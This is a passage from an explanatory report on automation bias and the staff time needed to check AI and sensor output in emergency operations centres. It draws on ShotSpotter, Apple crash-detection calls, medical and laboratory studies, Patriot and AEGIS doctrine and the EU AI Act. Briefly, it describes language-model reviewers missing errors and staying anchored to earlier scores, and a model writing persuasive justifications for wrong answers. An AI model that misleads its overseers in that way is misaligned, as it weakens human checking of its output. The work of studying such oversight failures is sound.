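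Chicago turned the sensors off in September 2024. According to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, response times to urgent calls that did not involve gunshots then improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas where the sensors had been. The analysis compared the six months before the change with the six months after, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). Response times fell across the whole city, though faster in the areas that had sensors, so the 4.2 minutes include the effect of whatever sped up responses elsewhere. The improvement is also about twice the delay that Topper and Ferrazares attributed to the sensors, which suggests that something else contributed.

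Some city council members disputed the analysis, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). SoundThinking, the company that sells ShotSpotter, also disputed it, objecting in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis has no peer review, no published method and no adjustment for the season. The company has an obvious interest, but its point about the season is good, because the earlier six months included the summer and the later six included the winter. The study by Topper and Ferrazares is better evidence because it could compare districts.

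### False crash calls from the ski slopes

In the winter of 2022–2023, dispatch centres in Colorado had to recheck alerts from Apple's crash detection, a small data fusion system that often misclassified skiers' falls as car crashes. The system combines data from a phone or watch's motion sensors, GPS, barometer and microphone to detect whether the owner has been in a severe car crash. If the owner does not cancel the alert, the device calls the emergency number and plays a recorded message with its coordinates.

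KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reports that Summit County received 71 automated 911 calls in one December weekend, and none involved an emergency. Dispatchers called each device back. If nobody answered, a deputy asked the ski patrol to check the location. The county's monthly count rose from 111 in November to 338 in December and 524 in January, according to Eastman's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. The head of the dispatch centre said the calls were desensitising her staff.

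The New York Times' *My Watch Thinks I'm Dead* (2023) describes a Sunday morning on which 11 of Summit County's 30 emergency calls came from crash detection. A sergeant who would normally have been on patrol spent the morning at a desk trying to reach the devices' owners. Dispatchers had to put other callers, some with real emergencies, on hold.

The best figure for the time involved comes from Cook County, Minnesota, where the one dispatcher on duty also looks after the jail's inmates. In Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*, the sheriff estimates that 155 false calls took nearly 30 staff-hours, or just under 12 minutes each. If Summit County's calls took as long, the 524 in January took about 100 staff-hours.

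In late December 2022, Brett Schroetlin, the sheriff of Grand County, Colorado, decided that dispatchers should ignore crash calls from the ski slopes if nobody was on the line. None of these silent calls had been a real emergency.

That record does not prove that the next one will be false. By a statistical rule of thumb, after n false calls in a row, the true share of real emergencies could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. After 500 false calls, that is 0.6%. If a 12-minute check always recognises an emergency, it is then worth making when missing one would be worse than losing

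12 / 0.006 = 2,000 staff-minutes,

or about 33 hours. Leaving an injured skier in the snow is surely worse than that.

Schroetlin's better argument was that ignoring an automated call from a busy slope would seldom leave a skier without help, because somebody usually sees the fall and calls. This argument does not apply to someone skiing alone in the backcountry, or to a driver. In the same season, two phones alerted dispatchers in Vail to a real car crash.

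Apple has since changed the software, but the false calls have not stopped. The Livermore Fire District describes them as a continuing strain on responders. A Newser story about a much newer model, the Apple Watch Ultra 3, quotes an Idaho deputy on the same problem with skiers. Neither source gives a count, so it is unclear how far the burden has fallen.

### When the software saves no time

Suppose a person needs m minutes to merge a record by hand and r minutes to review one that software has merged. If staff review a share s of the records, the software saves

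m − s × r

minutes per record, before counting the time it takes to run the software and correct its errors. If staff review everything and a review takes as long as merging by hand, the saving is zero.

Reviewing a merged record can easily take as long as merging the messages by hand, because both jobs may involve reading the same messages. To find out whether a driver's call and a highway crew's message describe the same flood on Mill Road, an officer has to read both, which is most of the work of merging them. If merging and reviewing each take three minutes, 400 records take 20 staff-hours with or without the software. An officer who reviews only a fifth of them saves 16 of those hours but leaves any errors in the other 320 uncorrected.

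*Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a conceptual paper about AI in scientific research, notes that checking takes time even when the output is sound. In the invented hour, staff who checked everything would spend 97% of their time on correct records. The paper also argues that better models may add to the burden by producing more material for people to assess.

A few studies have timed this kind of work outside emergency management. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) compared three medical device damage reports written with an AI tool with three written without it. The tool halved writing time and cut research time by a third, but the final review took twice as long, leaving a net time saving of 30%. Six reports are too few for a precise figure, but the saving would have been larger without the extra review.

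*Development and implementation of an LIS-based validation system for autoverification* describes how hospital laboratory staff tested software that releases results automatically. A new method automated much of the record-keeping and analysis, which cut the testing time from 452 hours to 275. But people still had to review 3,000 reports, which took 240 hours under either method.

In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), a person took 1,176 minutes to decide which of 1,131 research records were relevant. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, processed them all in 46 minutes in its fastest run. According to the paper, these times should not be compared directly, because one is human labour and the other is mostly waiting for a computer. Still, if the person had to screen every record again before trusting the model,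 the rechecking would take nearly 1,176 minutes.

The table compares these times with the earlier ones. The last column shows how large the loss from an error would have to be to justify checking records on the map, assuming each check takes that long, 3% of records are wrong, and checking finds 80% of the errors.

| Setting | What people checked | Staff time per item | Loss needed to justify a check |
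|---|---|---|---|
| Research review | Relevance of a record | 1 minute | 43 staff-minutes |
| Invented EOC | Merged record | 3 minutes | 125 staff-minutes |
| Hospital laboratory | Test report | 5 minutes | 200 staff-minutes |
| Dispatch centre, Minnesota | False crash call | 12 minutes | 500 staff-minutes |
| Police, Chicago | Gunshot alert | 64 minutes, shared among officers | 2,700 staff-minutes |

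Checks done at a desk took between one and five minutes. Checks took far longer when staff had to reach someone by phone or go and look. EOC staff often have to do one or the other, so the three minutes per check used in the examples may be too low.

### Checking after seeing the answer

The assumption that a check finds 80% of errors may also be too optimistic. People who know the software's answer before they look at the source can read evidence against that answer and still follow it.

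In the experiment described earlier, in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs with the help of sometimes faulty software, researchers also logged which pages of a drug reference the students opened. The instructions said that the software could be wrong and that students should believe the reference if the two disagreed. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that 45.9% of those who opened the page contradicting a false alert still followed the alert.

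Checks can miss errors, so an EOC could complete and log a check but still reroute buses around a flood that does not exist. If checks find only 54% of errors, the loss needed to justify a three-minute check rises from 125 staff-minutes to 185.

Some checks failed because the errors were hard to recognise, not because of the software. Without any software, 35% of students missed a dangerous prescription despite opening the page that would have exposed it. The figure was 46% when the software was on but failed to warn them. The difference of 11 percentage points may reflect the software's influence, but it is a rough estimate because fewer students opened the page when the software was on, and those who did may have differed from the rest.

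Students also spent less of their time in the drug reference when they had the software. The share was 34% without it, 27% when it was wrong and 18% when it was right. Students who followed a false alert had spent less of their time there than those who made no error. According to the paper, the reduced checking very likely caused errors. But careful students may check for longer and make fewer mistakes regardless, which would make the effect look larger than it is.

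Something similar could happen with the flood map. Suppose an officer sees "closed, flooding" on Station Road, then opens the crew's message and reads "water right up at the bridge". The message would seem to confirm the closure. A colleague who had not seen the map might ask whether the water was on the road or only in the river.

For the same reason, a second checker may add little. Suppose the first check finds 80% of errors. An independent second check would find 80% of the rest and leave 4% of the original errors. If the second officer sees both the map and the first officer's approval, they may find only 30% of the rest, which leaves 14% of the original errors. Either kind of second check doubles the staff time. About 0.6% of the records that pass the first check are still wrong, so spending another three minutes on each record is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more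 than about 600 staff-minutes. With the less independent checker, preventing an error would have to be worth more than about 1,600 staff-minutes.

Staff also cannot judge how well they have checked something by how confident they feel or how easy the check seemed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians assessed difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and reported less mental effort, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

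A centre could give the checking to another AI, but that AI may also miss errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports tests in which reviewers, apparently language models, checked a draft containing a wrong figure. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing the figure corrected it, and none of the 16 that let the error through had looked at such a line. These reviewers failed because they did not open the evidence, whereas many of the medical students opened it and still got the answer wrong.

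Trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added an average of 135 minutes of later repairs. Skipping the checks would have saved time overall only if repairing an error took less than about 95 minutes, and in the scenario it took 600. These times were set as part of the scenario, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure it in a real office.

Having an AI review the work does not guarantee an independent check. *Counting the Bandages* cites a finding that language models judging a piece of work stayed anchored to an earlier score even when warned to disregard it. It also cites an experiment on AI code review in which removing misleading information restored the reviewer's ability to find faults, but warning about it did not.

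*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, published from 1983 to 2015, in which people could both verify the automation and do the task themselves. Only six of the studies were in health care. The automation bias found in people with a single task typically occurred where the output was complex to verify. This fits the checking rule, since people have less reason to make a check that takes more effort.

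*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which Lyell also worked on, did not support the link with complexity. Students were no more prone to automation bias when prescribing eight drugs than when prescribing three. Perhaps the longer list gave them more checks to make, but no harder ones. The studies in the review also predate today's language models. A red line on a map represents one claim that an officer can look up, but a paragraph from a language model may combine six records, and the officer has to work out which record supports which part.

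### When staff can stop checking

People tend to check more after they have encountered unreliable output. In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Of those who had run into unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified what the AI told them, compared with 80.8% of the others. The survey did not measure how long the checking took.

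The checking rule also gives a point at which staff can stop. They can skip a check when the error rate is below c / (d × L). If an error would cost 1,000 staff-minutes, that is

3 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.375%.

*Counting the Bandages* recommends about 3/q error-free checks before a centre skips review, where q is the acceptable error rate. If the true error rate were q, that many records in a row would be correct only about 5% of the time. For an acceptable rate of 0.375%, the centre needs 800 error-free checks, which take 40 staff-hours. If an error would waste only 125 staff-minutes, 100 error-free checks are enough.

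A county could spread 800 checks over a year of ordinary incidents. The checks count only if the checker works from the sources before seeing the map, because a checker who follows the software will record its errors as correct. They must also cover the same kind of record, and the count must restart after any update to the software or the place-name list.

For the worst errors, no realistic number of error-free checks would justify stopping. If a wrong road in an evacuation route could do as much harm as losing 100,000 staff-minutes, the centre would need 80,000 checks without an error before it could stop. It should therefore keep checking the evacuation route every time.

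## Design, training and rules that change how people rely on the software

A county that checks its evacuation route every time can still change how long each check takes and how likely the officer is to notice an error. It can buy a display that gives officers quick access to the sources, decide what they look at first, and train them to expect certain faults. Researchers have tested these measures mostly in laboratories and in medicine. They have seldom recorded both over-reliance and checking time, so it is often unclear whether improving one makes the other worse.

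### Links to the sources

An officer who doubts that Mill Road is closed wants to read the crew's message and see when they sent it. If clicking the red line opens the message, the check might take 30 seconds instead of the three minutes needed for a phone call. Under the checking rule, that would lower the loss needed to justify a check from 125 staff-minutes to about 21, so many more records would be worth checking.

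Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check an AI's work. Participants reviewed answers that a language model had extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong but plausible. One group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

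People who saw the passages worked faster than those who saw the full article and judged the answers about as accurately. People who saw the explanations were also faster, but they accepted more of the answers and caught fewer errors. The researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, so it often produced justifications for wrong ones. A model that looks for faults might do less harm, but an EOC assistant that explains its own summary is probably more like the model in the experiment.

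The search looked for passages resembling the AI's answer, so in merged data it could miss reports that contradict that answer. A similar link on the Station Road bridge would bring up the resident's post, the radio item and the volunteers' entry, which all support the closure, but could leave out a crew's message that the bridge is standing. The display should therefore also list nearby reports that the software rejected or could not match. Irons and colleagues also found preliminary evidence that reliance on wrong answers was worse when the answers were complex, and they suggest giving people the full source in those cases. For a paragraph in a situation report, that could mean reading everything it draws on.

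Source links do nothing for a flooded road that has no record, since there is nothing to click.

*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes a disaster system that logged the time, model version and data sources behind every recommendation in a pilot with a city government. Lim reports that this increased trust among staff, who rated it 4.4 out of 5 on average. The rating does not show whether staff found more errors, and a log that made them trust a faulty system would be harmful. The log should at least help staff identify records from a bad feed more quickly afterwards.

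### Reliability for each feed

A single accuracy figure for the whole map doesn't show how accuracy differs between layers. Suppose that 12 of the map's 400 records are wrong, that these errors are spread across three feeds, and that each check takes three minutes and always finds any error.

| Feed | Records | Share wrong | Errors | Staff time to check them all | Staff time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
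| Gauges and other sensors | 300 | 1% | 3 | 15 hours | 5 hours |
| Calls and crew reports | 80 | 5% | 4 | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Social media | 20 | 25% | 5 | 1 hour | 12 minutes |

A "97% correct" label for the whole map would be accurate but wouldn't help officers decide which records to check. With an accuracy figure for each feed, one officer could check every social media record in an hour and find five of the 12 errors. The county would have to measure these rates itself, and rates from ordinary weeks may not hold in a hurricane.

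The wording of an accuracy figure may also matter. In the first of three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 people classified images of tissue for a fictitious disease with help from an AI. Some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some that it was right 80% of the time, and some read nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising the errors did more to stop people following wrong advice than emphasising the accuracy, although the two statements are equivalent.

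Earlier experiments by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute describe, found no difference between the two wordings. Compared with giving no figure, both made people trust the AI less and accept less of its advice. Accepting less advice is an improvement only if most of what people reject is wrong. Still, writing "1 in 4 wrong" beside the social media layer instead of "75% correct" takes no extra work, and the officer can read either in a second.

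An uncertainty display does the same for single records, for example by drawing a road in a paler red when the software estimates only a 60% chance that it is closed. This helps only if the percentages are calibrated, meaning that about six in ten roads marked at 60% are closed. Lim's system tests its risk estimates for calibration and attaches an uncertainty estimate to each recommendation.

The evidence that such displays help people catch errors is indirect. In the tests at regulated firms described earlier, a tool that cited its sources and stated its confidence roughly halved the output that people had to review, but the tests didn't separate the effect of stating confidence from that of citing sources. Skitka's students mostly followed the more reliable source when they had a reliability figure for each, though they were choosing between two sources on one page. An uncertainty display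 would also make some errors more convincing. For example, because the software counted one post three times, the map would show the closure as 96% certain, in its darkest red.

Too many warnings can also hide the one that matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots faced so many alerts that they struggled to recognise that the aircraft was stalling. A map with 200 roads marked "uncertain" could similarly overwhelm an officer.

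### Summaries instead of recommendations

Some researchers think software should organise the evidence and leave the conclusion to the user, who then has no automated answer to follow blindly. This approach fits the earlier finding that automation bias tends to grow when software recommends a specific action.

The best test for emergency work is *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and other providers from six US health systems to decide, under a time limit, whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each provider worked on some cases without AI, some with an AI summary of the patient's information, and some with both the summary and a recommendation. The researchers wrote the AI's output and made some of the recommendations wrong.

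Providers made more correct decisions with an AI summary and recommendation than without AI. The summary alone did not produce a significant improvement. Neither kind of support slowed their decisions.

This is some evidence against removing recommendations, but it does not show that they are better than summaries. The direct comparison found no significant difference, and with 35 people a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. The result also combines all decisions. Recommendations can increase the total number of correct decisions and still mislead people when the recommendations are wrong, just as Skitka's students did better overall with an aid that caused most of their omissions.

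The recommendation may have succeeded because it appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already reached a view and could use it to check their own reasoning. An EOC assistant that opens with a recommendation such as "send the buses by the back road" would not give the officer that chance. Some providers liked having a check, but others did not want recommendations, which they thought lacked nuance and could bias them.

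### When an explanation helps

Vendors often offer explanations as the remedy for over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit, so an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking take less effort than doing the task unaided. On this view, explanations should help most when the task is hard or the stakes are high.

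When a closure on the map is explained as "closed because the crew's message at 18:50 reports water, 5 metres from this point", the officer can check it quickly by opening that message. "Closed because of multiple consistent reports" sounds just as good but doesn't identify anything to check. The experiment by Irons and colleagues is consistent with this. The passages contained evidence that people could compare with the answer, while the written explanations mainly gave them a reason to accept it.

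Explanations have a poor record overall. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 review and meta-analysis in which adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, explanations can increase medical providers' confidence in an AI even when they think the explanations are bad.

An online experiment from 2026 suggests why explanations can help or harm. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with advice from an AI, and showed some of them which features had influenced each piece of advice. The researchers counted how often people abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice.

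Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, which had two opposing effects when the AI was wrong. Perceived transparency was directly associated with people abandoning their own judgements less often. But people who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both of these were associated with abandoning their judgements more often. There were no comparable effects when the AI was right, so the extra trust did not help people accept good advice.

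Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw an explanation. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility by questionnaire, so the links between these are correlations, and people who trust an AI for some other reason may also find it transparent. The task was also low-stakes, and its answers were hard to verify. The responsibility finding is more convincing because it matches the result of Skitka's flight experiment. Matschak and colleagues do not report how explanations affect checking time in a setting like an EOC, but an officer who has to read one for each of 40 closures will need several extra minutes, even if none of the explanations is useful.

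### The order of work

A centre can also change its procedures without buying anything. The table gives the time each procedure would take for the invented map of 400 records, assuming that checking a record or merging one by hand takes three minutes.

| Procedure | Staff time before the disaster | Staff time during it |
|---|---|---|
| Write down a judgement before seeing the map | None | About one extra minute per record |
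| Check only the 80 riskiest records | The time to set and test the risk scores | 4 hours |
| Run the software in parallel with manual work | 20 hours for each trial of 400 records | None once the trials are over |

Writing down a judgement before seeing the software's answer is meant to stop that answer from shaping how the officer reads the evidence. An officer who has read "water right up at the bridge" and written "unclear whether the road is flooded" is harder to persuade that the message confirms a closure. Mastrianni and colleagues cite several studies in which this procedure, or a deliberate delay before the advice appeared, made people accept less AI advice, whether it was right or wrong. People also found such systems less useful.

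Under time pressure, people seem to stick to whichever answer came first. In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, people saw an AI's prediction first, and those with less time adjusted wrong predictions less. In another, people made their own decision first, and those with less time were less willing to give it up for the AI's recommendation. In a third, showing the recommendation first led to faster answers under time pressure, with similar accuracy. None of the participants were experts in the tasks, which included estimating counts and choosing medication.

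For an EOC, this suggests reserving the procedure for a few important decisions where staff have evidence of their own. On the route from the caravan park described earlier, four people needed nine minutes to check 12 stretches of road. Writing down a judgement would add a minute of staff time per stretch, so the four would finish in 12 minutes and the evacuation order would still go out on time. Doing this for all 400 records would add 6 hours and 40 minutes of staff time. The procedure is also pointless when the officer knows nothing about a road and has no source for it, since the written judgement would be a guess.

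Checking by risk saves the most time during a disaster, but how much it helps depends on the accuracy of the scores. Lim's system sends a recommendation to an operator when its confidence falls below a threshold, along with the sources and the uncertainty estimate. The triple-counted bridge, at 96% confidence, would pass this check. The system also limits how many people a message can reach and allows staff to reverse it. These safeguards do not require the software to detect its own mistake, so they are better suited to an error like Los Angeles County's false evacuation alert. Lim does not report how many errors the operators caught.

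In parallel running, also called shadow testing, staff keep using the old method while the software produces a map that nobody acts on. It is the only one of these procedures that can find floods missing from the software's map. Suppose staff working by hand mark 45 closures, the software marks 40, and 36 of them match. That leaves nine closures marked only by staff and four marked only by the software. Checking these 13 takes about 39 minutes and gives the county an estimate of both kinds of error. The 36 matches may still include shared mistakes, because both methods use the same reports.

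Testing the software on 400 records before a disaster takes 20 staff-hours, or half a week for the single employee that many local offices have. Greenberg and Anderson still consider small emergency management agencies good places to try new tools, because these agencies change direction quickly and can use exercises and shadow testing at low risk. A county could spread the work over several minor floods, but it would then learn little about how well the software works in a major one.

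### Warnings about AI error

A warning is the simplest form of training. In their second experiment, Vicente and Matute gave 100 people a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased, and gave 98 others no warning. Everyone then classified 60 tissue images with help from an AI that kept making the same type of mistake, followed by 25 images without it. The warning made people less likely to adopt the AI's bias.

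The third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI. People with AI support still made more errors than this group, and the warning gave only some protection. Whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or misses made no significant difference.

This experiment is a harsh test of AI support, because the AI was wrong on a fifth of the images and people can do this kind of task well by themselves. In an EOC, nobody can read 400 messages unaided in an hour, so staff may do better with imperfect software than without it. But the experiment shows that people can know about the risk, have the evidence in front of them and still do worse than they would without the AI. The warning takes seconds to read, but the experiments do not show whether it makes people spend longer on checks.

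The last 25 images raise a different concern for emergency managers, because people in an earlier study by Vicente and Matute kept making a biased AI's mistakes after they stopped using it. If software regularly ignores water reports on minor roads, staff may come to treat those reports as unimportant, and could then ignore them when they check by hand or when the system goes down.

### Practice with planted failures

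An exercise can let staff experience the software's errors instead of just reading about them. The organisers could load the data from a past storm, add six false closures to the map, delete six real floods, and record how many of the 12 errors the staff find and how long they spend looking. The exercise would take no staff time during a disaster. It would also provide the missing measurement of automation bias among EOC staff, especially if a second group worked from the same reports without the software.

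Some evidence suggests that people rely less on an aid after seeing it fail. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start were less inclined to follow its advice later. In the fault-finding task described earlier, an aid's failures also affected complacency more strongly than its successes did. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not remove complacency, perhaps because people who practise with a working system mainly learn to expect it to work.

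The exercise could teach staff to distrust the software too much. Vicente and Matute warn that a bad first impression can make people excessively reluctant to use an AI. If 12 of the 40 records in an exercise are wrong, staff will see an error rate of 30% when the true rate may be 3%. The organisers should explain this difference afterwards and show staff the records that were right. They should also include silent errors and missing floods, because an exercise full of absurd mistakes would train staff to find errors they already notice.

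Training has to continue when the software changes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its steering assistance. Tesla updated the software with more alerts and an optional text summary, but provided no training or certification. Four months later, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into the update. Emergency managers may likewise get only a note about the update when a vendor adds a language model to their old status board.

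### Two missile systems and two doctrines

Staff also learn from their organisation's standing orders how far to rely on software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles, can classify them as friendly or hostile, and can fire without a human decision. The Army and the Navy gave their crews different instructions for using these systems.

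The Army's 2002 guidance for the Patriot missile system made automatic engagement the default, because crews have little time to decide when a ballistic missile is approaching. Critics said that training relied on rote drills instead of practising judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In the friendly-fire incidents of 2003, the system sometimes ran in a semi-automatic mode that required a person to approve each engagement, and operators approved targets it had identified wrongly. County officers who must approve every closure could likewise approve mistaken ones if they learn that the correct response is always to approve.

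The Navy favoured human judgement over automation in using its AEGIS system. Several trained sailors work on identifying each radar contact, even when the system could do it automatically, and a 1991 manual warns that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may malfunction. Yet in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected correct output from AEGIS before shooting down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had received warnings of an attack.

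The comparison makes it plausible that doctrine affects which kind of error an organisation makes, but it is weak evidence of how much. It covers a few disasters in which people were under great stress, and it does not count how often each doctrine led to a correct decision. The Navy manual was also published three years after the Vincennes incident, so it does not show what that crew had learned.

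Under the manual, a Patriot crew must assume that an aircraft is an enemy if it does not identify itself correctly and time is short. An EOC also needs a rule for what to assume when information is missing. Many centres may already have one without having chosen it, because a road with no report looks open on a map that shows only closures. A centre could instead require staff to treat unreported roads on evacuation routes as unknown, which would have prompted a check of the nursing home's back road. Checking would take a few minutes per route, and EOC staff usually have more time than a Patriot crew.

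### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. *Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, applies to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers, the companies that develop or sell these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

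The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, which the article describes as trusting the system's results automatically or too much. The article emphasises this particularly for systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as fusion software does. It does not name the opposite problem of distrusting a good system, or limit how much checking a system may require. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

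The experiments by Vicente and Matute suggest that awareness alone is a modest safeguard. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, objects that the Act puts the duty to raise awareness on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The paper also says that courts and regulators would find awareness hard to enforce. A vendor could display a warning on the login screen and claim to have complied. Article 14's provisions on interpreting and overriding the output are probably stronger, because a regulator can test whether a user can open the sources or correct a closure.

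None of these rules apply yet to the systems discussed here. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, an amendment moved the start date for the Act's listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A European city could therefore buy a high-risk system in 2027 and use it for more than two years before the rules apply.

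### Does the Act cover an EOC's map?

The list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, and AI that dispatches emergency first response services or prioritises their dispatch. It does not mention situational awareness or data fusion. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, add detail but may change.

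The draft says first response services may include operation centres that manage information for disaster risk management. An emergency operations centre could therefore count as a first response service, but that alone does not make its software high-risk. The classification depends on what the provider intends the software to do, as the draft's examples show.

| Example in the draft guidelines | Classification | Closest case described earlier |
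|---|---|---|
| Listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker recognise life-threatening cases | High-risk | The cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen |
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send staff | High-risk | An assistant that proposes which command post gets a boat |
| Identifies flood-prone areas or monitors social media, with no link to dispatch | Not on the list | A general flood forecast |
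| Interprets flood risk data before a likely emergency, for analysts and a commander to confirm | On the list but exempt | A forecast used to place boats in advance |
| Combines data from responders, drones and sensors for a commander at the scene | On the list but exempt | The common operating picture |

The last example is closest to data fusion. The Commission exempts it because the system only presents existing, factual information in a structured way, without evaluating it to decide which casualties come first. If the final guidelines keep this reasoning, an EOC map that only shows merged reports will probably fall outside the high-risk rules, including the one about automation bias. Lim's claim that the Act treats disaster-related decision systems as high-risk is broader than the draft supports.

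The exemption fits fusion software imperfectly, though. A red line on Mill Road is the software's estimate that two reports describe the same flood and that the flood is real, rather than an existing fact that it passes on. The more the software infers, the harder it is to call its output factual information in a structured form, and the draft does not specify how much inference the exemption allows.

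Two other passages limit the exemption. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to approve the output. And if several AI tools work together and materially influence a decision, regulators should judge them as one system. A platform that merges reports, forecasts the river and recommends where to send rescue crews could therefore be high-risk as a whole, even if its map would be exempt when sold separately.

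This gives vendors a reason to leave recommendations out. The trauma experiment suggests that users might lose a benefit as a result, since only the version with recommendations clearly improved decisions. But a summary can mislead an officer just as a recommendation can. A map that fails to show water on the back road can lead an officer to send buses there, even if the software never recommends that route.

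### Guidance in the United States

The most detailed recent guidance for US emergency managers is voluntary. Greenberg and Anderson's report, from a coalition of nonprofit organisations, recommends that AI support human judgement, that officials remain accountable for decisions, and that a person validate AI output before anyone acts on it. It also recommends pilots before full use, continuing training from the vendor, and using the tools in routine work so that staff already know them when a disaster happens.

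The Act places most of its oversight duties on the company that sells the system, while the US guidance leaves oversight to the agency that buys it. This is a heavy demand on an office with one employee, especially as the guidance does not specify which outputs need a full check and which need only a glance. It also reports no data on whether validation catches errors.

It does suggest questions to ask before buying, such as whether a product has performed well in the real world or only in simulations, and whether the vendor is open about its shortcomings. Experts named performance most often as a criterion for choosing a product, while the risk of error or misuse came eleventh out of 14. Managers may struggle to get answers, since Jensen and colleagues found that emergency managers have little standardised information about how AI products perform in their kind of work.

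The coalition plans a playbook for testing AI tools, a course that covers how to review AI output, and pilots with participating jurisdictions. The pilots would be a good chance to plant known errors in a merged map and time staff as they look for them. The Department of Homeland Security is funding research at PNNL on where AI could benefit EOCs.
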